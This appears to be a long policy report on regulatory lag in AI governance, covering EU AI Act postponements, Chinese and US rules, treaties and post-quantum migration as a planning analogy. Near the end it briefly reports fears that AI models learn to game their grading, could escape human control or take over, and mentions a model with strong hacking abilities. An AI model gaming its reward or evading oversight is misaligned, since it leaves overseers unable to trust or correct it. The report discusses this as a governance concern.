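Some governments were late in appointing their national regulators for the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, but does not state how many of the 27 countries missed the date. Appointing a regulator requires no new technology, and the Commission had already taken five countries to court for a similar failure under the Digital Services Act.

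Only approved firms may carry out outside assessments under the act. These assessments apply to AI in certain regulated products and to some biometric systems, which identify people by features such as their faces. A firm cannot get approval until its country has an authority to grant it, so a delay in setting up the authority also delays the assessors. Approval must also specify which kinds of AI a firm is competent to assess, but legislators did not add the list of codes for this until 2026.

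### The 2026 amending law

The Commission proposed to amend the act in November 2025, nine months before the high-risk duties were due to begin. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that legislators expected to agree in late April 2026 but disagreed over AI in regulated products. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May. A European Parliament timeline gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the Official Journal records that Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the high-risk duties.

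Besides changing the dates, the regulation lightened some duties. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as high-risk. Most AI in machinery will come under the EU's machinery law instead.

The regulation added one ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the regulation entered into force. Companies may not sell AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Companies did not have to wait for a harmonised standard.

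The postponement will have a lasting effect on which systems must comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt from them unless its maker significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. By moving the date, legislators gave companies another 16 months to launch stand-alone systems that qualify.

### The missing chapter on general-purpose models

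The 2021 proposal classified AI mainly by its use. A program for ranking job applicants was high-risk because hiring decisions greatly affect people's lives. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because developers could adapt the same model to rank applicants, write code or answer medical questions.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal, while legislators were still negotiating. The 2021 draft had no chapter for the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Parliament and the Council added one covering models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Their makers must document how the models work, and makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

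The duties for general-purpose models were added to the Act late, but they took effect before the high-risk duties, which legislators had planned from the start. The general-purpose duties began in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, whereas the high-risk duties will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. One reason is that the general-purpose duties could begin without harmonised standards, because companies can follow a code of practice instead. The code offers weaker legal protection than harmonised standards, because following it does not create a presumption that a company complies. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models.

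Critics of early legislation can cite this history. The Commission spent years on a classification that missed what became the most prominent kind of AI, an early mistake of the sort the Collingridge dilemma predicts. Legislators had to fix the classification during negotiations, while standards experts worked from a text that kept changing.

But it also helped to have a bill already under negotiation, because legislators could add a chapter to it and already had a structure for supervision and negotiators who knew the subject. If the Commission had first proposed the law on the day ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had taken the same 39 months, the law would have been published in about February 2026. The duties for general-purpose models would have begun in early 2027, about 19 months later than they did. The delay might have been longer, since this estimate allows no time for writing the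 proposal, but a short law on general-purpose models alone might have passed more quickly.

On balance the early start helped. Rewriting part of a draft took less time than starting a new law would have, and the experts would probably have finished even later if they had started in July 2024. Even on the original 23-month plan, they would then have finished in June 2026, two months before the high-risk duties were due, with no time allowed for delays or the Commission's check. The mistake was to set a start date for companies without allowing for late standards.

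### Prudence or bought time

Legislators defended the delay as a way to avoid unnecessary costs. If the high-risk duties had begun on 2 August 2026, companies would have had no listed standard to follow. Each would have had to work out its own way to comply, and regulators in 27 countries might have judged the results differently. A small company could have paid for an assessment of its product and then had to change the product when the standard arrived.

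The delay harms people the act was meant to protect. A job applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects must wait another 16 months for the act's protections, although existing laws against discrimination still apply. Companies that prepared on time also gained little over those that waited. Companies have now seen that the EU will postpone its deadline, whereas agencies making year 2000 repairs knew that theirs was fixed.

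The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes to the act "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels only bought itself more time. In Raposo's view, the requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and will still be too demanding in December 2027. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies find the EU's wider effort to simplify its laws too slow, while digital-rights groups say it goes too far.

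The postponement was justified for duties that depend on missing standards, but it will solve the problem only if the standards arrive in time. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC planned to have them ready by the end of 2026, about 14½ months later. If the remaining standards overrun that plan by the same ratio as EN 18286 overran the first plan, about 1.6, they will take 23 months and be finished in September 2027. The Commission took three months to list EN 18286 after its adoption. At that pace, it would list the others in December 2027, the month the duties for stand-alone systems begin.

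This may be too pessimistic, because the experts had done much of the work by October 2025 and have since shortened the procedure. But the new timetable is also tight elsewhere. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how companies should monitor their high-risk systems after sale. If it takes until then, companies would have three months to apply the guidance.

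## AI rules in China, the United States and elsewhere, 2022 to 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but other governments responded within a year. Italy's data protection regulator blocked ChatGPT after 120 days, China had binding rules in force after 258, and US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI after 334. All three could act without waiting for a legislature. By December 2026, the US Congress had not passed a general law on advanced AI.

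### The first responses to ChatGPT

| Response | Days after 30 November 2022 | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT | 120 | EU privacy law, applied since 2018 |
| China's rules on generative AI take effect | 258 | The internet regulator's existing powers |
| Biden signs the executive order | 334 | Presidential powers, including a 1950 defence law |
| EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 373 | New law |
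| The AI Act enters into force | 610 | New law |
| The act's duties for general-purpose models begin | 976 | New law |

The last three rows describe the same law, so the EU's response took 12 to 32 months, depending on which milestone ends the count. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) uses the AI Act's entry into force, at 610 days.

The Italian regulator acted quickly because the General Data Protection Regulation already allowed it to stop a company from processing personal data. The regulator suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on Italians' data, and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age question. The European Commission had proposed the regulation in January 2012, so the regulator's 120-day response followed more than eleven years of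 preparation, most of it for other purposes.

Regulators can use existing powers quickly, but only for the purposes legislators wrote them for. Italy's regulator could act on the misuse of personal data, but not on a model that helped someone break into a computer network. The privacy law it enforces also led companies to release some AI products late in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that such delays have become rarer, perhaps partly because regulators explained how the law applies to language models. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the EU or Britain late.

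### China's rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, can issue binding rules without a vote in the legislature. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, it published rules on "deep synthesis", its term for text, images and sound generated by AI. They required companies to label such content. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, argues that ChatGPT made these rules, including their terminology, inadequate almost at once. The regulator then wrote a second set for "generative AI", which took effect on 15 August 2023.

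Neuillé is too harsh in calling the first attempt "obsolete". The labelling duty was still useful, and the regulator could build on the earlier rules instead of starting over. Writing narrow rules one after another also let the regulator correct a mistake in one within months.

In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before it launches an AI service that could influence public opinion. By April 2026, 868 large-model services had completed the filing, according to IRM UK's *How China Made AI Governance Operational* (2026). The rules also require AI output to respect official ideology, so China's speed in regulating AI partly reflects how much the government wants to control what people read. The government has been slower with broader legislation. In 2023 it listed a general AI law among the bills it was preparing, but two years later it had not sent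 one to the legislature.

### A study of lags in four jurisdictions

A study published in June 2026 measured how long the United States, Britain, the EU and China took to regulate six AI milestones. They included ChatGPT, its successor model GPT-4, driverless cars, and AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. For each milestone and jurisdiction the author recorded three dates:

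- T0, when the developer announced the new capability
- T1, when the government first addressed it in an official document
- T2, when the first binding rule took effect

The recognition lag is T1 − T0, the response lag is T2 − T1, and the total lag is their sum. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT, and the duties for general-purpose models began 51 months after the proposal. The EU's total lag for ChatGPT is therefore

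−19 + 51 = 32 months

The negative recognition lag flatters the EU, because the 2021 proposal had no chapter on models of this kind.

| | Median total lag, each milestone counted separately | Median total lag, related milestones merged |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.2 months | 31 months |
| European Union | 32 to 62 months | At least 62 months |
| United States and Britain | Not reached | Not reached |

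The separate count includes China's rules of August 2023 twice, 8.5 months after ChatGPT and 5.0 months after GPT-4, while the merged count avoids this repetition by grouping related milestones. The merged count probably also starts from the earliest model in each group. OpenAI described GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in May 2020. China's deep synthesis rules took effect 31 months later and the EU's duties began 62 months later, which matches both merged figures.

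The EU figure is a range because some of its cases were unfinished when the study's data ended in December 2025. The United States and Britain have no median because calculating one requires about half of the cases to have ended, and too few had. The merged figures are the better guide to how long a government takes to regulate a new kind of technology. The separate figure of 10.2 months is closer to how long China took to update existing rules.

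Lags also varied by subject. China had binding rules for driverless cars after nine and a half months, and the United States had them after 24 months. No jurisdiction had a binding rule for AlphaFold 2 five years after it appeared, although a program that predicts protein shapes may not need one.

These results are fragile because one person chose the milestones and decided which documents counted, there were only six milestones, and many of the cases were unfinished. For example, China's deep synthesis rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and already covered AI-generated text. If they count as the first binding rule for ChatGPT, China's lag falls from 8.5 months to 41 days. The study also did not record when anyone had expected the rules to be ready, so it measured delay but not whether people misjudged how long the rules would take.

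Failure-First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* instead measured the time from when someone documented a failure of an AI system to when an authority could enforce a rule against it. Only 9 of its 90 cases had reached enforcement, with a median of 2,032 days, or about five and a half years. The quickest, in which a near-miss between a driverless Waymo car and a school bus led to a recall, took 65 days. The slowest, racial bias in a program that predicts reoffending, took more than eight years. The median leaves out the 81 unfinished cases, so the median for all 90 would be longer.

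The June 2026 study also lists government actions on AI between 2015 and 2025. The rate rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 a month afterwards, without a major disaster. Governments usually tightened the rules for civil aviation and medicines after people had died. Public attention may have been enough to move governments this time, but the study's statistical tests could not show that it was the cause.

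### Biden's executive order

Biden's order, signed on 30 October 2023, gave federal agencies about 150 tasks, many due within 90, 180 or 270 days. After a year, the White House reported that agencies had completed all of the more than 100 tasks then due, on schedule. The Government Accountability Office independently checked 13 of the requirements on managing and staffing AI and found all of them complete.

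The order's tasks were easier to finish on time than most rules. Many were reports, guidance documents or appointments, which an agency could complete without getting industry's agreement or defending them in court. The president's staff had also chosen the deadlines and were following up on them. The Commerce Department never issued a final version of the most important rule for companies, a September 2024 proposal that developers of the most powerful models report regularly on their training and safety tests.

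President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders without Congress. Some of the agencies' work survived, but without the framework that had coordinated it.

Presidential deadlines can also slip. In May 2025 Trump gave the White House science office 90 days to revise its guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. No revision had appeared by June 2026, so the work had taken 13 months, at least four times as long as Trump had allowed.

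### Laws in US states and South Korea

State legislatures acted while Congress did not. Their laws had mixed success in starting on time.

| Law | Signed | First start date | Later start date | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, discrimination by high-risk AI | May 2024 | February 2026 | June 2026 | At least 1.2 |
| California, marking of AI-generated content | September 2024 | January 2026 | August 2026 | At least 1.4 |
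| California, safety of the most advanced models | September 2025 | January 2026 | None | 1 |
| New York, safety of the most advanced models | December 2025 | January 2027 | None | Not yet known |

Colorado's law resembles the high-risk part of the EU AI Act. It required companies to take care that software used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate, but, as with the EU act, there was no agreed way to test for this. The law's supporters and the companies could not settle on amendments, so in August 2025 legislators postponed its start.

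The California and New York laws on advanced models require less, mainly that large developers publish their plans for managing severe risks and report serious incidents. The leading companies were already writing such plans voluntarily, so they needed little time to prepare. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes this focus on transparency partly to the controversy over an earlier California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, so the three months between the signing of the later California law and its start don't include the year lost to the veto.

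Illinois has since joined them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a strong argument because a duty to publish a safety plan does not go out of date when a new kind of model appears. But such a duty only shows whether a company kept the promises it chose to make.

South Korea passed a broader law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, a year after the government promulgated it. But officials promised not to impose fines for at least another year. Japan and Singapore rely mostly on guidance and cooperation with industry, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), and so have avoided the problem of start dates.

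### Three federal proposals

For much of 2025 and early 2026, the US federal government opposed state laws on advanced AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the White House's change in attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock thought its safety provisions were the best yet proposed at the federal level, but that overriding state laws would make the law do more harm than good. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech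 Pace* points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Three Senate proposals, including one to ban superintelligence, also had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

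The three most serious proposals by early December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
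| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills they discuss. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts to comment on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could order a company to halt almost as soon as the act passed, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this "a very, very long wait" and the act's biggest problem.

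Eighteen months is short by historical standards. US agencies take 500 to 600 days on average to turn a published draft into a final rule, which would use up most or all of the 18 months, even without counting the time needed to write the draft. The regulator would also have to hire evaluators and agree on the tests they would run.

| Earlier task | Time allowed | Time taken or now planned | 18 months at the same ratio |
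|---|---|---|---|
| UK codes on illegal content and children's safety | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| US government's list of AI skills | 18 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | 24 months | 40 months | 30 months |
| US remote identification rule for drones | 24 months | 54 months | About 41 months |

If the president signed the act in July 2027, its main measures would be due in January 2029. If they were late in the same proportion as the middle two cases, they would be in use in January 2030. The British codes show that 18 months can be enough, but Ofcom was an established regulator and had known for more than three years that it would probably get the job. The Commerce Department has a small AI testing centre to build on, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

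Companies' duties under the SAFE AI Act might also begin after 18 months even if the regulator had no standards for judging compliance. Congress would then have to choose between postponing the duties and enforcing vague ones, as the EU had to in 2026. Officials would not need standards to use the power to halt a dangerous model, but they would find it hard to recognise the danger before evaluators were in place.

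The 18 months also start only when the bill becomes law. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* suggests that saving time before a law passes helps more than saving it afterwards, but most of the difference it found comes from its choice of scenarios. In its simulation, passing a law a year earlier reduced the burden on society by 64 percent and moved the midpoint of the rollout forward by a year. Halving a two-year rollout reduced the burden by 30 percent and moved the midpoint forward by only six months.

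The White House is trying to move faster. Its new task force on superintelligence has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Treaties

On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

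Few treaties have been that quick. The times in the table start from the first formal step towards negotiations, such as a UN resolution or the opening of talks.

| Treaty | First step | Years until states could sign | Years until in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial ban on nuclear tests | 1958 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1961 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
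| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1985 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Complete ban on nuclear tests | 1994 | 2.7 | Not in force after almost 33 |
| Ban on anti-personnel mines | 1996 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Minamata Convention on mercury | 2009 | 4.6 | 8.5 |

The median time is 4.6 years until signature and 8.3 years until entry into force. These are well-known treaties, not a random sample, and all of them were signed, so treaty efforts in general probably take longer.

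Negotiators have sometimes met the deadlines they set themselves. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister invited governments to sign a ban on landmines in December 1997, and 122 did. Diplomats also finished the Montreal Protocol and the text of the mercury treaty on time. More recent efforts have run late. Countries planned to agree on how to handle pandemics by May 2024 but did so in May 2025, taking 1.4 times as long as planned. Talks on plastic pollution were due to end in 2024 but broke up without a treaty in August 2025.

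The mine ban is the closest precedent for a one-year plan, but it was quick partly because its supporters went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. An AI agreement without those three countries would not cover most of the companies that build the most advanced models. The Montreal Protocol did include the major powers, but it concerned a few chemicals made by a small number of manufacturers, who expected to be able to sell substitutes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with past arms control and rates the conditions for AI as less favourable on most of eight dimensions, though these ratings are qualitative.

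UN work on AI has been slow. A UN expert called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2013, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017 to discuss them. In July 2023 Guterres asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, describes progress as "halting, at best". One reason is that governments cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The countries most able to deploy such weapons have also been the least willing to accept limits.

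A non-binding framework would be easier. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, took two years, as planned, to prepare its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. That is still twice as long as Guterres proposed. In September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI, which has no power over any government or company. The panel first met in July 2026.

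## Working backwards from a forecast: from quantum code-breaking to AI

Guterres asked for a global AI framework within a year, but he did not derive that deadline from when countries will need one. Cryptographers do work backwards from a forecast. They expect a large quantum computer to break much of today's encryption one day, so they compare the time left until then with the time needed to replace that encryption. By the same calculation, there is little time left to prepare for AI. If a two-year preparation has to be ready by the end of 2029 and runs as late as the first European AI standard did, it would have to start by May 2026.

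### What a quantum computer would break

In *key establishment*, two computers that have never been in contact agree over an open line on a secret key, which they then use to encrypt their messages. A *digital signature* lets a computer check who sent a message or software update and whether anyone has altered it. Both usually depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time, such as finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given number hundreds of digits long. A large enough quantum computer could solve these problems with a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody is known to have built one.

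Attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) gives this "harvest now, decrypt later" threat as a main reason for urgency. The paper was written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for US federal agencies. Encryption that uses the same key to lock and unlock a message is less vulnerable to quantum computers, and NIST does not expect to replace its standards for it.

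### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that replacing the vulnerable encryption would be "neither easy nor fast", and that systems meant to keep long-term secrets should change first. The rule named after him compares three quantities, which the NIST mathematician Moody (2016) presented at a conference as follows:

- x: how long the information has to stay secure
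- y: how long it takes to replace the existing encryption
- z: how long it will be until someone builds a large quantum computer

If x + y > z, the replacement has started too late to protect all the information.

Suppose a hospital begins replacing its encryption at the start of 2027 and needs 6 years. Its records have to stay secret for 10 years, and a quantum computer arrives in 12. Then

10 + 6 = 16 > 12

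The hospital sends its last vulnerable record at the end of 2032. That record should stay secret until the end of 2042, but anyone who copied it can read it from the start of 2039, four years too soon. To protect every record, the hospital should have started four years earlier, in 2023.

Signatures are usually less urgent. An attacker gains little by storing signed messages, because a forgery works only while someone still relies on that kind of signature. So x is close to zero for most signatures, and the hospital has six years to spare.

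The least certain quantity is z. Moody cited a 2014 estimate by the physicist Matteo Mariantoni that building a machine able to break a common form of encryption would take a billion dollars, a nuclear power plant and 15 years, which pointed to 2029. In October 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reported a warning from Microsoft and other companies that such a machine could appear within five years.

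### A standard that arrived near its planned date

NIST began working on quantum-safe encryption in 2012, according to slides by its researcher Chen. In February 2016 Moody announced NIST's plan to invite cryptographers everywhere to submit methods, study the submissions for three to five years, and have draft standards ready two years later.

NIST accepted 69 submissions as complete. It cut them to 26 in January 2019 and to 7 finalists and 8 alternates in July 2020, while outside researchers tried to break them. It chose four in July 2022.

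| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Formal call for submissions | Autumn 2016 | 20 December 2016 |
| Submissions close | November 2017 | 30 November 2017 |
| Draft standards | November 2022 to November 2024 | 24 August 2023, for three of the four |
| Draft of the fourth standard | About August 2024 | Not listed by June 2026 |
| Final standards | No date in the 2016 plan | 13 August 2024, for three of the four |

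The actual dates come from NIST's *Workshops and Timeline*. Counted from February 2016, the plan allowed 81 to 105 months for the drafts, and the first three drafts took 90 months, so the overrun ratio is between 0.9 and 1.1. NIST also kept to a later version of the plan, given in Chen (2020), which scheduled the drafts for 2022 to 2023.

Inside Quantum Technology's *Second Round of NIST's 'Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process' Underway* gave a tighter date, reporting that NIST wanted new standards ready by 2022. The final standards missed that date by about 20 months. But NIST itself had planned to have only drafts by then, so the reporter may have meant the choice of methods, which NIST made in 2022.

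The fourth standard, based on a method called FALCON, has overrun by more. In August 2023 the US government expected a draft "in about a year", according to *Comments Requested on Three Draft FIPS for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). In a June 2026 memo, the White House still treated FALCON as a possible future standard. By then 34 months had passed instead of about 12, an overrun ratio of at least 2.8.

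NIST did well on the first three partly because it allowed so much time. It gave itself a minimum of almost seven years, while the European Commission allowed 23 months for its AI standards. NIST also forecast a two-year range, which is easier to hit than a single date. It ran the whole process itself and did not have to wait for a legislature to settle what the standards were for.

### A migration that has barely begun

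A standard protects nobody until companies build it into their products and organisations install them. Moody and colleagues wrote that this has historically taken 10 to 20 years. At that pace, the standards finished in August 2024 would be in use between 2034 and 2044. A 2022 presidential memorandum had set a target of 2035 for federal systems, near the early end of that range.

President Trump shortened the timetable by executive order in June 2026. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026) gives agencies until the end of 2030 to use quantum-safe key establishment in their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 to use quantum-safe signatures. The Hacker News (2026) calculated that this makes the target four to five years earlier. National security systems are handled separately.

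Two days after the order, Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, set out the phases in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

| Years | Work |
|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | Inventories, planning and training |
| 2027–2028 | Pilot projects and first migrations |
| 2028–2030 | Key establishment in priority systems |
| 2031 | Signatures in priority systems |
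| By 2035 | All remaining systems |

Agencies had 120 days, until 22 October, to submit their own plans, which had to align with NIST's report on the transition. NIST published the final version on 27 October, five days after the plans were due. Agencies could work from the 2024 draft, but they could not be sure which of its terms NIST would keep. Under the final version, NIST deprecates the two main vulnerable families of encryption after 2030, whatever the key length, as Ivezic explains in *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). It will disallow them altogether after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

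By Mosca's inequality, the migration may already be too late to protect many secrets, even though the first official deadline is still four years away. If Microsoft's five-year warning is right, a quantum computer could arrive in October 2031, ten months after the 2030 deadline. A message an agency sent in the old encryption just before that deadline would then be safe for only ten months, even though the agency had finished migrating on time. Vought's memo puts the arrival more vaguely in "the coming decade". If that means mid-2036, the same message would be safe for five and a half years, which is still too short for many medical or diplomatic records.

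Coker reports that NIST wrote that the new deadlines "leave little margin". Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems, and Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish their migrations in 2029.

This change should be easier than the move to IPv6 in one respect. During the switch, two computers can use both an old and a new method and combine the results into one key, so an attacker has to break both methods. A computer that supports the new method can still fall back on the old one when it contacts a computer that doesn't. But buyers have to pay now for a benefit that nobody will notice until much later, the same problem that slowed IPv6.

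### Forecasts of advanced AI

Planners need a date for AI too, and the experts who spoke publicly in late 2026 disagreed widely. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reported on a November talk in Toronto by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, by November 2029. He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people had expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

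Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect slower effects but give no date. They agree that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they think how fast people and organisations change will matter more than how fast the technology does. They also see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

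Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow, which supports the earlier dates. In October, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

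Eighteen months is a short record, and neither revenue nor a mathematics score shows when AI could do great harm. Forecasters have also expected progress too soon. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Todd's results are a good reason to take early dates seriously, but they do not show that the earliest forecasts are right.

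### Latest starting dates for AI

Mosca's inequality can be rearranged to give a starting date, with the planned time corrected for the usual delay:

latest start = date of need − (planned lead time × overrun ratio)

The table takes a preparation that its planners expect to last 24 months and multiplies that by three ratios of actual to expected time. The ratio is 1 for a plan that runs on time, 1.8 for the first European AI standard, and 4 for the integration of drones into US airspace, which is still unfinished. At these ratios, the preparation would take 24, 43 or 96 months. Christiano's three years run out around the end of 2029, and the end of 2027 falls early in that period. The 2035 date represents slower progress and is not anyone's forecast.

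| Date of need | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.8 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | End of 2025 (passed) | May 2024 (passed) | End of 2019 (passed) |
| End of 2029 | End of 2027 | May 2026 (passed) | End of 2021 (passed) |
| End of 2035 | End of 2033 | May 2032 | End of 2027 |

By December 2026, five of the nine starting dates had passed. If preparations are needed by the end of 2027, a plan started then would be a year late even if it ran on time. If they are needed by the end of 2029, only a plan with little or no delay would still work. A planner who expects the danger in 2035 but allows for a delay like that of drones has to start by the end of 2027, as does one who expects the danger in 2029 and no delay.

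If work planned to take 24 months starts in January 2027, it can take 36 months, or 1.5 times as long as planned, and still be ready by the end of 2029. To be ready by the end of 2035, it can take 108 months, or 4.5 times as long as planned. To be ready by the end of 2027, it would have to take 12 months, half the planned time. The dispute over how early to begin includes what to do when the starting date has already passed.

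An agency has less time to spare than it thinks if planners underestimate how long their task will take or forecasters expect AI to arrive later than it does. Suppose that in January 2027 an agency expects to need a rule for AI in 60 months and to take 24 months to finish it. The table shows what happens if the rule takes 43 months, if AI arrives in 36 months, or both.

| | AI arrives in 60 months | AI arrives in 36 months |
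|---|---|---|
| Task takes 24 months | 36 months to spare | 12 months to spare |
| Task takes 43 months | 17 months to spare | 7 months late |

The agency could survive either mistake alone, but not both. A planner who checks each estimate separately and finds a comfortable margin both times would miss this.

### Why to plan for a late case

Allowing for the average overrun does not protect a planner against the longest one, which does the most damage. If the three ratios above are equally likely, their average is about 2.3, so the 24-month plan takes 54 months on average. A planner who starts 54 months ahead will be ready in two cases out of three, but about three and a half years late in the other.

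How much extra time to allow depends on what lateness costs. Economists use a standard rule for shops that must decide how much stock to order before they know the demand, and it works here too. The chance of being ready in time should be at least

cost of a month late ÷ (cost of a month late + cost of a month early)

If being a month late is as bad as being a month early, planners should aim for a one-half chance of being ready on time, and allowing for a ratio of 1.8 is enough. If being late is more than twice as bad, the target rises above two-thirds, and planners have to allow for a ratio of 4. The main drawbacks of finishing early are the expense and the risk that a rule will need revision. When the danger is a loss of control over AI, a month without protection could plausibly be far more than twice as bad as finishing a month early.

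Averaging the date of need causes the same problem. If the need is equally likely to arise at the end of 2027, 2029 or 2035, the average date falls in the spring of 2031. A plan that is ready then would be too late in two cases out of three.

NIST applied similar reasoning to encryption in its 2016 call for submissions. It wrote that the transition to quantum-resistant encryption had to come well before anyone built a large quantum computer, so that stored information would no longer be sensitive by the time someone could read it. NIST did not wait for an agreed forecast of when such a computer would be built.

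### Where the calculation is weak

Breaking a particular form of encryption is a single event that experts can define in advance. AI has no equivalent event, because its abilities arrive at different times and people disagree about which of them are dangerous. For computer hacking, the date of need arguably passed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. For an AI that could escape human control, the date could be 2029, much later or never. A table with three dates therefore shows only how the answer changes with the date, not how likely each date is.

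The overrun ratios are weak evidence too. The 1.8 comes from one standard, and the 4 depends on a broad reading of what Congress meant by integrating drones. On a narrow reading, that ratio is 1.3. Late projects also attract more attention than punctual ones, so a collection of well-known cases will tend to exaggerate the usual delay. Multiplying an estimate by an overrun ratio suits plans that assume everything will go well. In the case of NIST's drafts, the planners had already allowed plenty of time, and multiplying their shortest estimate by 1.8 would have meant starting more than four and a half years earlier than necessary.

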